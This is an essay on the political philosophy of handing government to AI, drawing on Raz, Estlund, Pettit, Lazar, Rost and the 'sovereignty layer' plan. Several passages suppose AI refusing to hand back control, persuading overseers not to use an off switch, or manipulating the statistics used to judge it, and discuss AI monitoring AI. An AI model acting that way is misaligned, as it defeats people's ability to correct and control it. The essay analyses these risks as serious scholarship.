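Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that handing power to AIs would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the present course may disenfranchise far more beings, because it could leave large numbers of digital minds without rights. He suggests that giving AIs basic political rights is one promising way to hand over power. If digital minds can have interests of their own, this is a serious argument for giving them a vote. The argument doesn't depend on whether they would govern well, just as the case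 for human suffrage doesn't depend on every voter being wise.

### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that the normal way to establish someone's authority over a person is to show that the person would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the authority's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. He calls this the *normal justification thesis*. On this view, authority is a service to the people who obey it.

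A heart patient who uses several medicines might choose the right dose 80 percent of the time on her own, while an AI system would choose it 95 percent of the time. If she follows the system's instructions only when they match her own judgement, she will take the dose she would have chosen anyway and still be right 80 percent of the time. To be right 95 percent of the time, she has to let the instructions replace her own weighing of the reasons. Raz called this *pre-emption*, and it distinguishes authority from advice.

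Raz's thesis does not require an authority to be human or elected, so it seems to support AI rule. If citizens would act better on their own reasons by obeying an AI system than by deciding for themselves, the system has authority over them. The argument does not assume that everyone is selfish, since many citizens' reasons include a concern for other people. But Raz also placed several limits on authority, and they matter a great deal to this argument.

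Raz thought that authority can vary by person and by subject. A government might have authority over most people on the safety of medicines, but not over an expert pharmacologist who knows more than its officials. An AI system that surpassed every human would remove that kind of exception, but its authority would still have to be justified separately for each subject. Success with medicines would not give it authority over school curricula. Few governments meet this standard either, and Raz accepted that most states claim more authority than they have.

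Raz also held that authority extends only to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. This includes doses of medicine but probably not the choice of a spouse, even if an AI system would choose better. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) gives a smaller example. A friend asked the AI model Claude to improve on the fastest computer-assisted run through the video game Pokémon Blue, which the friend had never attempted, and had a new world record within a couple of days. This would satisfy someone who just wanted a faster run, but it would do almost nothing for someone who wanted to become good at the game.

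Raz's theory therefore makes it crucial whether governing is more like medicine or marriage, but does not settle which it is. A supporter of AI rule can point out that a single voter among millions decides very little, and so has little independence to lose. A critic can answer that a people may have an interest in running its own affairs that is not just a matter of how much influence each member has.

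The people subject to an authority must also be able to know that it meets these conditions. They need not check every directive, and Raz allowed them to reject clear mistakes. He distinguished clear mistakes from large ones with an example from arithmetic. If exactly one number in a long sum has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is wrong by thousands may look normal until someone repeats the calculation. An AI government's worst errors might well be large but hard to notice.

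Even if an AI system passes all these tests, good reasons to obey it do not by themselves give it a right to command. The philosopher Stephen Darwall argued that a person who ignores an expert may be foolish but does not wrong the expert, who has no standing to demand obedience. Governments, however, do demand obedience and punish people who refuse. The heart patient may have excellent reasons to follow the AI system's instructions, but those reasons alone do not entitle anyone to force the pills on her.

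### What would count as a government's accident rate

Written out in full, the comparison of governing with self-driving cars runs as follows:

1. Once machines drive more safely than people, keeping people at the wheel costs lives.
2. Drivers' wish to stay in control does not justify those deaths.
3. Governing is like driving in the relevant respects.
4. So once AI governs measurably better than people, people should stop governing.

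The claim about cars is well supported. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a driver and had about 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than the researchers estimated for human drivers in the same areas. Safer cars also benefit other road users, who never agreed to bear the risk, and this strengthens the case for eventually restricting human driving.

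Even for cars, good evidence takes a great deal of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was below the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. In general, showing with that confidence that a rare event has a probability below *p* per unit of exposure takes about 3/*p* units without the event.

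Suppose, for illustration, that elected governments commit a catastrophic blunder once every 50 years in each country. By the same rule, AI governments would need to go about 150 country-years without one, such as ten years in 15 countries, to show that they do no worse. The calculation also assumes that the countries are independent, which they would not be if one AI model governed them all, because a single flaw could affect every country at once. A trial could show sooner that an AI government handled ordinary business well, but people most need to know about the rare disasters before making a delegation permanent.

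A larger problem is choosing what to count. The closest equivalent to an accident rate may be forecast accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25. An AI system with an excellent score would be useful for predicting what its policies were likely to do, but the score would not show which results those policies should aim for.

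Broader measures have their own defects. A government that minimised avoidable deaths would ban alcohol, motorcycles and mountaineering. A government that maximised economic growth might neglect people who could not work. A government could raise reported happiness by lowering people's expectations, much as Dubarle feared in 1948. Combining the measures requires someone to decide how much growth is worth one life, and voters disagree about this.

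Some public services do have something like an accident rate, such as how often air traffic controllers fail to prevent collisions or benefit offices fail to pay people what they are legally owed. If an AI system did these jobs better over a long period, refusing to use it would harm people for little gain. The analogy with driverless cars supports a good deal of such delegation, but not handover, because a passenger in a driverless car still chooses the destination and can get out.

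### Central banks and courts as precedents

Democracies already let unelected officials make important decisions. Central bankers set interest rates, and in many countries judges can strike down laws. If this is compatible with democracy, and an AI system could do such work at least as well under the same rules, then letting it do the work should be compatible too.

The case for independent central banks rests largely on credibility, not only on superior knowledge. Politicians who promise low inflation have a reason to break the promise before an election, when cheap credit makes voters feel better off. Businesses and workers expect this, so they raise prices and wages in advance. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the general problem in 1977. A central bank that does not take orders from ministers makes the promise more credible. An AI system with no party or career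 might make it more credible still, as long as nobody could secretly change its aims.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for this kind of delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). He meant them for agencies run by people, but the table applies the main ones to an AI system that sets interest rates and to one that sets income tax.

| Tucker's condition | AI setting interest rates | AI setting income tax |
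|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers can specify the goal | Yes, for example 2 percent inflation | Only in part: they can specify revenue, but they disagree about fairness |
| Public preferences are fairly stable | Mostly | No, parties fight elections over taxes |
| Politicians have trouble committing themselves | Yes | Sometimes, for example over tax breaks for supporters |
| The tools work, and outside experts can judge their use | Yes, unless the system's reasoning goes beyond what economists can follow | Same difficulty |
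| No major choices about values or who gets what | Roughly, though rates affect savers and borrowers differently | No, such choices are the main business of tax policy |
| The legislature can supervise | Yes, with effort | Harder, because there is no agreed measure of success |

So the precedent applies fairly well to an AI central bank but poorly to an AI tax authority. Tucker also wanted the law to set out an agency's powers and procedures, and to specify in advance what happens in an emergency outside its mandate. He relied partly on central bankers' desire for a good reputation to keep them to their task. An AI system might have no such desire, and its designers would then need another way to keep it to its task.

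The precedent is also open to criticism. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge amounts of government bonds, which raised the price of assets owned mostly by richer people. Tucker himself worried that central bankers had become too powerful. In October 2022, inflation in Britain reached 11.1 percent against a target of 2 percent. Energy prices caused much of the rise. Members of Parliament could still summon the governor and demand an explanation, and Parliament could have changed the law.

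Courts seem a better precedent for broad AI authority because judges settle disputes about values, but their power is limited. They rule only on cases that others bring to them, they have to publish reasons, and legislatures can usually respond by changing the law or, with more difficulty, the constitution. In 1788 Alexander Hamilton defended the proposed American courts in *The Federalist* by arguing that they would control neither the army nor the budget and would depend on the executive even to enforce their judgments. An AI system would be comparable to such a court only if it gave reasons people could assess and left enforcement to someone else.

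### From automated services to a final say over weapons

Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* (Astral Codex Ten, October 2026) treats the state as a service provider that people may one day automate. If a state exists to keep people safe, settle their disputes and build their roads, then what matters is how well it does these things, and an aligned AI might do them better than officials.

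Dean Ball has expressed a similar hope from a libertarian perspective. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a May 2026 essay, he calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity" that people tolerate because no civilisation could exist without it. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* quotes him as adding that AI may one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new forms of civilisation possible. Ball writes that this intrigues him as a classical liberal and frightens him as a conservative.

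The service view works well for issuing passports and less well for the rest of government. Customers who dislike their electricity supplier can usually find another or use less power. A state makes people pay for services they did not order, decides which services exist, and punishes those who refuse to cooperate. Elections give citizens some of the protection that customers get from being able to leave. An automated state would need elections or an equally good substitute, however efficient its services were.

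Alexander describes five versions of handover, from a narrow one to one called "God". Zhou sums up the most extreme idea as the claim that, given a superintelligence of godlike intelligence and benevolence, people need only ask it to "arrange the universe as you see fit". This is hard to dispute as a conditional claim. If a being is perfectly wise and kind, and kindness includes caring about what people want for themselves, its actions will take proper account of every objection. It might even decline the offer and leave people in charge. But the argument assumes perfect wisdom and kindness from the start, so it doesn't show what to do with an AI system that is merely very intelligent and seems kind.

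A more limited and much more detailed version appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* reported on the scenario on July 9, 2026.

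In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, says the two countries would track almost all AI chips, move them to data centres that each side can inspect, and gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as able as the best human experts, keep these systems under heavy guard, and use them to work on alignment. Once people were very certain that the systems were fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give the systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders would keep the "policy layer", which covers day-to-day decisions. If someone attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI in control of the missiles would refuse.

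The argument for this step resembles the case for central banks more than the case for epistocracy. In the scenario, the dangers that remain by 2040, such as nuclear war or cheating on the agreement, come from people. An aligned AI with the final say over weapons would protect people from each other's worst decisions. It would not need to be wiser than they are about taxes or schools. The proposal also has to be compared with existing arrangements, under which an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

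But a final say over force is a very large power. In 1922 the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later supported the Nazis, defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning the emergency in which normal rules no longer apply. After a disputed election, each side might accuse the other of attempting a coup and order the army to stop it. An AI that controlled the weapons would have to decide which orders were lawful, and in doing so it might choose the government.

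Such a handover would also be hard to make revocable. If leaders could easily take the missiles back, the arrangement would not restrain a leader who wanted to misuse them. If they could not, they would keep control of even the policy layer only because the AI let them. Requiring several governments to agree before taking back control might reduce the problem, but it would not help if the AI itself proved untrustworthy and refused to comply. Handing over the sovereignty layer would therefore cover a fairly narrow range of decisions but be close to permanent.

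The case for letting AI decide depends entirely on the alignment work having succeeded. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that something like the plan happens at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

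### The argument from competition

The last argument does not require AI to be wise or people to want it in charge:

1. Companies, armies and countries that let AI decide will act faster and more effectively than those that wait for people.
2. Over time they will defeat or replace the others.
3. So control will pass to AI whether or not people approve.
4. So people should hand over control deliberately, while they can still choose the terms.

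The first three steps are a forecast with some merit. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, writes that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence will gain unheard-of economic and military advantages. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon says that taking powerful AI seriously has been "the single most important predictor of success for any entity" in recent decades, and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it. But the firms that have profited most from AI so far still have human boards and chief executives. Their success shows that building and using AI is profitable, but not that giving it the final say would be.

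A simple game shows how competition could lead to a handover that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to keep people in charge or hand over to AI. If both keep people in charge, each gets 3 points. If only one hands over, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both hand over, each gets 1. Each country does better by handing over whatever its rival does, getting 4 points instead of 3 if the rival keeps people in charge, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival hands over. Competition therefore leads both to hand over and leaves each with 1 point, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by keeping people in charge. If handing over were good for both countries, it could be recommended for that reason, without appealing to competition.

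The final step still has some force. If people are going to lose control anyway, it would be better to give it to an aligned system after careful preparation than to lose it to whichever system is ahead. But this argument holds only if the loss is unavoidable, and believing that it is can help cause it, because each country may hand over control for fear that the other is about to.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticises Alexander's wish to leave room for a plan in which the more careful AI companies build dangerously powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same plan as open calls for American dominance, since both assume that the good side must get there first. The criticism is strong because every competitor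 can regard itself as the good side. If they all act on that belief, they leave less time for the safety work that was supposed to justify the race.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handover but doubts that anyone has offered a stable alternative to it. Except for not building superintelligence at all, he thinks the proposals he has seen either involve something worse or would soon collapse. He discusses a proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak accepts that this will fail on the present course. Mowshowitz replies that it would require a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

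That is a fair challenge to people who reject handover and still want superintelligence soon. But it does not show that handover is desirable, and the lack of a good plan in December 2026 does not mean that none is possible. Rivals have sometimes agreed to keep people in charge. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no inspections and required little of either side, so it is only weak evidence that countries would keep people in charge when the gains from automation were large.

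Competition also threatens the option of not building superintelligence. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years and that the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades. It assumes that China might hide about 1.5 percent of its computing power, and cites an estimate that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to become decisive, but better chips and methods would make cheating easier. The plan therefore treats delay as a way to gain a decade or two. Whether countries could renew such an agreement for longer depends on inspections and political will, so an argument about who would govern best cannot settle it.

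## Objections from equality, consent and public reasons

Several philosophers would deny that an AI system had a right to rule even if, for decades, it governed a country better than any elected legislature could. Their objections concern the standing of the people who have to obey, so good results might outweigh the objections but cannot refute them.

### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund broke the case for rule by the wise into three claims: that some political questions have true answers, that a few people know those answers better than everyone else, and that their knowledge gives them authority over the rest. He accepted the first two claims but rejected the third, replying to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He called the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

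Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of a friend who spends on impulse and likes risky bets. You invest well and care about your friend, so you would manage the friend's money better, but this doesn't entitle you to manage it. A critic can answer that the friend mostly loses the friend's own money, while foolish voters harm other people. Harm to others can justify interference, and somebody should step in if the friend is gambling away the children's rent. But the harm doesn't settle who may interfere. Even the best investor in the street could not just take the friend's bank card, and a court would have to appoint someone.

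Under Estlund's test, nobody may coerce people without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. A wide range of reasonable views count as qualified, but crazy or vicious ones do not. Rule by human experts fails the test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Even if everyone agreed that educated people knew more, a qualified critic could suspect that they shared a bias nobody had yet identified.

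A superintelligence with a public record would do better. If it had published forecasts of revenue, unemployment and crime for thirty years and beaten every human forecaster, denying its skill would be as unreasonable as denying that astronomers can predict eclipses. But a record of forecasts does not show which aims to pursue, so a qualified citizen could accept the whole record and still reject the system's choice of aims. Hidden bias would also remain a worry, since it could affect the decisions that no forecast tests.

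Democracy may not pass Estlund's test either, because a thoughtful admirer of Plato could reject majority rule. Estlund replied that majority rule needs less defence, since it ranks nobody's judgement above anybody else's. But the majority still gives orders to the people it outvotes, who may have excellent reasons for disagreeing. A test strict enough to exclude every AI system might therefore exclude every government. A looser test would probably admit an AI system with a narrow task and an excellent record, but not one that also chose society's aims.

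Some of a ruler's actions can be justified even if the ruler has no right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate but still had good reason to enforce the law against murder. Similarly, an AI system with no right to govern might be justified in preventing a war, but people would still have grounds to object to its being in charge.

### Who is whose superior

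Thomas Christiano, Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff defend democracy as a way for citizens to live together as equals. Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can see for themselves, and that an equal vote does this when citizens disagree about justice. Kolodny objects to anyone being another person's social inferior, as a servant is to a lord, and thinks an equal opportunity to influence political decisions helps prevent this. Viehoff compares citizens to friends, who do not settle disagreements by asking which of them is more powerful. For all three, a government of experts could make very good decisions and still place some citizens below others.

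These arguments concern relations between people, so they may not count against a machine. Under an AI government that listened to no one, a billionaire and a cleaner would have equal influence, because neither would have any. Influence is less equal in existing democracies. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy once the wishes of the affluent and of organised interests were taken into account. Other researchers have replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most of these questions, which makes their separate influence hard to measure. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that all real democracies fall short of equal influence, and conclude that legitimacy comes in degrees.

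Whether AI rule can make people more equal depends partly on what kind of thing the AI is. If it is a being with a will and social standing of its own, it becomes everyone's superior, and citizens are equal only in their subordination to it. If it is a tool, they are subordinate to whoever directs it. To escape the objection, a defender of AI rule needs a system that nobody directs and that has no will or social standing of its own. People would then be subject to its decisions as they are to the results of a lottery, without becoming its inferiors.

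Such a system may be possible, but it would satisfy Kolodny more easily than Christiano. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that subjects may be unable to tell whether a ruler with far greater abilities treats them as equals, even when it does. The system would also give no weight to any adult's judgement about how to live with others. Parents can treat all their children equally in this way, but few adults want to be governed like that.

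### The kind master

Philip Pettit, the philosopher most closely associated with non-domination, gives the example of a slave whose master is gentle and never interferes. The slave is still dominated, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Likewise, Pettit holds that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it. On this view, a permanent AI government would dominate people however well it treated them, but one they really could remove might not.

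Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, thinks Pettit asks for too much. Nobody can eliminate every possibility of interference, so Lazar defines liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. By this standard, an AI system that was almost certain never to abuse its power could threaten liberty less than an ordinary prime minister does. That is a good reply to Pettit, provided people can estimate the risk and act if it rises. It does not commit Lazar to supporting AI rule, because he treats equality and collective self-determination as separate values and thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

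Legal limits might turn the master into an official. Rost gives the example of the Roman dictator, whom the republic appointed in emergencies for at most six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the office's success to conditions that might not hold for a superintelligence. The dictator was not far more capable than other Romans, he lived among people who expected him to step down, and he would have suffered for refusing. The usual remedies for domination are to rewrite an official's powers, add supervision or appoint someone else. These do little when the power comes from a gap in ability. Even an off switch would not help if the system could persuade the people who control it not to use it.

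This argument also applies to a superintelligence that only gave advice, since it would be just as able to manipulate people. Pettit's standard therefore seems to condemn building one at all. Non-domination is a more useful guide for weaker systems, which people can understand and switch off. It favours keeping the staff and skills needed to do without such a system, as well as the legal right to dismiss it.

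### Reasons that citizens can check

Public decisions can also wrong people by being impossible to argue with. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher distinguishes the complaint that decision-making algorithms collect and use personal data in secret from the complaint that they work in ways people cannot understand. He considers the second at least as serious because it limits people's ability to take part in public decisions.

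Danaher builds his argument on Estlund's. If results make a decision legitimate, and someone is better at finding the right result, there is a case for giving them the authority to decide. Estlund had in mind a stable group of generally wiser people. Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, points out that the better judge might be better only at certain decisions or for a limited time. Many algorithms fit that description, so they could take over decisions one office at a time without anyone proposing rule by algorithm.

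Tax enforcement shows how people might lose their role in official decisions. In one arrangement, software picks returns to audit when an official asks. In a second, it searches constantly and issues summonses, which officials can decline to carry out. In a third, no official is involved. Even in the first, which looks safest, the official who asked for the list has no better grounds for questioning it than anyone else if the software relies on patterns too complicated to put into words. Danaher thinks that rejecting such systems would sacrifice real benefits, and that attempts to keep people meaningfully involved will probably fail.

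Lazar is more hopeful because he asks for a more limited kind of understanding. He thinks power over a community is legitimate only if a reasonably competent citizen can find out that those who hold it have the right to it and are using it properly. He imagines a town that wants 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up rubbish you did not drop. The constable cannot prove the appointment, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority.

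To avoid this, citizens need to know which rules a model applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the decision, and who approved its use. They do not need to know how every part of the model works. If an AI system set income tax, a taxpayer could learn that the legislature had fixed the revenue target, that people with equal incomes and circumstances owed equal amounts, and that religion had played no part. The taxpayer might still not know why the top rate was 41 percent rather than 39.

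Some people find even this too demanding, since patients will take a drug that works for unknown reasons over an inferior one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that medicine has three advantages: trials can measure whether the drug works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Decisions about bail often have none of these. If a judge detains a defendant because software predicts another arrest, nobody will know what the defendant would have done if released. Lazar's reply is convincing about bail, but much of government is closer to medicine. For example, a health ministry can test an opaque system for sending vaccination reminders by using it in half the country.

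Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that good reasons are enough, even when everyone can understand them. John Rawls argued that the basic terms of a constitution should rest on *public reasons*, which citizens can accept whatever their religion or philosophy. Stone and Mittelstadt think such reasons cannot settle more detailed questions. Software that predicts reoffending will sometimes flag people who would not have reoffended and sometimes clear people who go on to commit crimes. Adjusting it to make fewer mistakes of one kind usually produces more of the other. Reasonable people disagree about how many wrongful detentions are worth one prevented robbery, and no reason they all share will settle the number.

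Someone therefore has to choose, and Stone and Mittelstadt want that person's authority to come from a democratic process. Legislatures would set limits and leave the technical details to specialists, as they do with insurance, where a parliament decides who may sell policies and forbids discrimination but does not set each customer's premium. This amounts to a revocable mandate. Like the tax mandate, it is weak because some technical details, such as the balance between the two kinds of mistake, are also choices about values.

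### When people cannot follow the explanation

So far the difficulty has been that a system's reasons are hidden or hard to extract. Rost calls this *opacity* and regards it as an engineering problem that better tools might solve. *Incomprehensibility* is a different problem, in which the system lays out all its reasoning and people still cannot follow it. A determined reader can get through a judge's 200-page opinion because judge and reader think in broadly the same way. Rost calls this rough similarity *cognitive comparability* and argues that theories of legitimate government have always tacitly relied on it. A superintelligence would be useful because it could think in ways that people cannot, so restricting it to reasons they could follow would remove much of its advantage.

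The AI system could still offer a simplified explanation, as a good doctor does. But a very capable system could probably find a simple, persuasive explanation for almost any decision, so people could easily feel they understood a decision when the explanation was false. They could ask a rival AI system to challenge the explanation. This would help where an answer is easier to check than to find, as with a crossword. It would help less with a pension reform whose effects depend on forty years of economic change, because people would have to choose between two arguments they couldn't follow.

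Citizens might instead ignore the reasons and judge the system by its results, which is roughly what Raz's theory of authority would suggest. Rost sees two obstacles. The system's policies might change society so much that nobody could say what would have happened without them. The system could also predict which statistics people would use to judge it, and influence those statistics. People could look for better ones, but perhaps only the system could tell whether these measured what people cared about.

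The loss of understanding would weaken several safeguards at once. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer questions in parliament, and its governor can still be dismissed, so one safeguard makes up for the weakness of another. But all of them require somebody outside the bank who can judge how well it is doing. Rost argues that if nobody could judge an AI government, its published reasons, its answers to questions and the threat of dismissal would all lose their value. Another oversight committee would then achieve very little.

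It is somewhat circular to judge a system defined as beyond human understanding by a standard of public understanding. Rost acknowledges this and replies that existing institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission, get mixed results when judged by the same standards. The standards are therefore not impossible to meet, but superintelligence still fails them largely because of how it is defined. It is an open question whether real AI systems will be incomprehensible or only opaque, and Rost accepts that the failure of public reason could be repaired if they are only opaque.

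Even in the worst case, people could keep some of what Lazar wants. They could understand the procedure around an incomprehensible decision, including who authorised the system, what limits it had and whether it stayed within them. This would let them challenge an abuse of power, but they would lose the ability to argue that the system had decided wrongly.

### Whether people can consent to it

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover to AI, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to one. Most people have not consented so far, and Williams describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the general public. Public opinion could change, so it matters whether a vote in favour would be enough.

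Consent normally counts only if it is informed and voluntary, and Stone and Mittelstadt argue that it is voluntary only when people have a reasonable alternative. Teslo quotes a laboratory employee who feared that everyone might die without a handover. People who voted for a handover out of that fear would be choosing under duress, even if the threat was real and their choice sensible. They would also be agreeing to a government whose future decisions they could not foresee or perhaps even understand. If 60 percent voted yes, the other 40 percent would not have consented. Losing voters accept this in ordinary elections partly because they will be able to vote again.

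Delegating political decisions to an AI system could make a community less self-determining even if the decisions turned out well. Lazar imagines a person who bases every decision on an astrologer's advice and prospers by sheer chance. He thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right, and that the same holds for a community. The comparison is somewhat unfair to a competent AI system, which would not succeed by luck, but the point about understanding applies even if the adviser is reliable. A person who asked an infallible adviser where to live, whom to marry and what to work for would have done little to direct their own life, however successful it was.

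John Stuart Mill considered a more drastic surrender in *On Liberty*, a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He thought that society should generally let adults make their own choices, including foolish ones, but that the law should not enforce this contract. His reason was that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and by selling himself he gives up any later use of it. The principle of freedom, Mill wrote, cannot require that he should be "free not to be free". An electorate that voted for a permanent AI government would similarly be using its power to govern itself to give up that power.

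The comparison is imperfect because a slave owner uses the slave for his own purposes, whereas an aligned AI system would serve the people it ruled. They would keep their homes, friends and religions, and might have more private freedom than before. Each would lose one vote among millions, a small part of anyone's liberty. Mill's argument therefore applies more to a people's freedom to govern itself than to each person's freedom to live as they like.

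The political case is also worse than Mill's because the man who sells himself binds only himself, while a permanent government also rules people who were not born at the time of the vote. The voters' own consent cannot justify binding those people. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not tie up its future. He calculated from life expectancy tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that every constitution and law should lapse after that period.

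Madison replied that this would cause chaos, that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones do, and that people who leave a law in place can be taken to agree with it. He was right about the chaos. But silence signals agreement only when objecting could change something, and under a permanent government it could not. Germany's constitution does forbid voters to abolish certain principles, including democracy, and this limits what one generation can do to the votes of the next.

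Supporters of handover can fairly reply that keeping people in charge may also limit future generations' choices. A nuclear war would leave them with fewer choices than any AI government would. Bentham's Bulldog worries about AIs that lock in the moral beliefs of twenty-first-century humans, so he wants to hand power to AIs that keep reflecting on their moral views. That would protect people in 2200 from the prejudices of 2026, but it would not give them a say, because the AIs could change their views regardless of what those people thought.

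One compromise, based on Jefferson's idea, is for the AI system's mandate to expire unless each generation renews it. The limited AI authority that Rost examines includes regular renewal of this kind, but Rost also describes how renewal could become a formality. Legislatures pleased with the system's work would give it authority over one subject after another. Each step would be lawful and popular, but together they could leave the next generation with no practical choice except to renew.

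### A machine that infers the popular will

Some proposals try to avoid these objections by having the AI follow the people's wishes rather than its own judgement. Isaac Asimov described an extreme version in his 1955 story *Franchise*. Older characters remember when everyone voted, but a supercomputer called Multivac now has so much data about the country that an election is no longer needed. It picks one ordinary man as the voter of the year, interviews him and works out who should govern.

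Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss the story alongside real tools. Researchers have used language models to predict how people would rate a policy statement, based on opinions they gave earlier, and to write statements that many of them would support. A government could in theory use such predictions instead of votes. The government might then reply to Estlund that the AI was not the boss, because it only carried out the public's instructions.

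That reply assumes that the public has given one set of instructions. Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists apart from a procedure for forming it, and illustrate this with seven voters who rank three options:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

If the option with the most first places wins, A wins with four. If each first place earns two points and each second place one, B wins with nine points to A's eight. Both methods are reasonable, so a machine that could read all seven minds would still have to choose between the methods.

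Elections face the same problem, and a legislature could solve it for the machine by choosing a method in advance. But what people want also depends on how and when they are asked. They may answer differently in secret and in public, and many make up their minds only during a campaign, after hearing the other side, so before the campaign there may be no settled opinion to infer. Voting is also an act, and correctly predicting how someone would vote does not mean that they have voted, just as correctly predicting that a woman would accept a marriage proposal does not make her married.

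Revel and Pénigaud see a further danger if people believe the machine. When elected politicians claim to act for the people, their opponents can deny it, and the argument continues until the next election. If everyone accepted that Multivac knew exactly what the people wanted, dissenters would seem to be disputing their own wishes. A country could check the predictions by holding real referendums on a random selection of questions. That would be a good test of accuracy, but it would protect citizens only if the real vote prevailed whenever it differed from the prediction. Revel and Pénigaud would use the technology to help people understand one another's views, and they warn against making its output binding.

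### A delegate for every citizen

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi 2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI agent trained to reflect that person's values and political opinions. The agents would read every bill and vote on it. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their agents and could step in on any issue they cared about. This would bring back direct democracy without requiring everyone to spend time reading legislation.

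Voting on each issue separately can produce a set of laws that nobody wants. Suppose citizens fall into three equal groups. The first wants to cut taxes and maintain spending, and accepts a deficit. The second wants to cut taxes and balance the budget, and would reduce spending. The third wants to maintain spending and balance the budget, and would leave taxes alone. Each position is consistent, but two-thirds of their agents would vote to cut taxes, two-thirds to maintain spending and two-thirds to balance the budget, which cannot all happen. Legislatures deal with this by bargaining over packages. The agents could bargain too, and far faster, but citizens would then be bound by millions of deals they had not seen.

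Another weakness is that an owner whose agent votes several hundred times a year will probably check only a handful of those votes. After a few years, the agent may be voting on opinions its owner no longer holds, or the owner may have begun to take opinions from the agent. Lavi recognises that false information online could mislead many agents at once, and proposes putting basic principles in a constitution that is hard to change. If most agents ran on one company's model, a small bias in that model could also decide close votes across the country.

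Lavi is less persuasive about privacy. An agent must hold a detailed record of its owner's politics to vote as they would. Lavi replies that people care less about political anonymity than they used to, and might not need it once power was widely shared. But people would still have employers, landlords and relatives, and the secret ballot protects voters from them too.

The two designs meet different objections:

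| Objection | AI that infers the popular will | AI delegate for each citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing better gives no right to rule | Partly met: the system claims no superior wisdom, but does claim to know what people want | Mostly met: each agent acts on its owner's authority |
| Political equality | Met only if citizens accept the method that combines their views | Mostly met, unless rich people can buy better agents |
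| Non-domination | Not met, unless a real vote can overrule the system | Partly met: owners can overrule their own agents, but have little control over the supplier |
| Reasons and contestation | Poorly met: "you wanted this" is easy to understand and hard to check | Partly met: an agent can explain its own vote, but not a bargain among millions |
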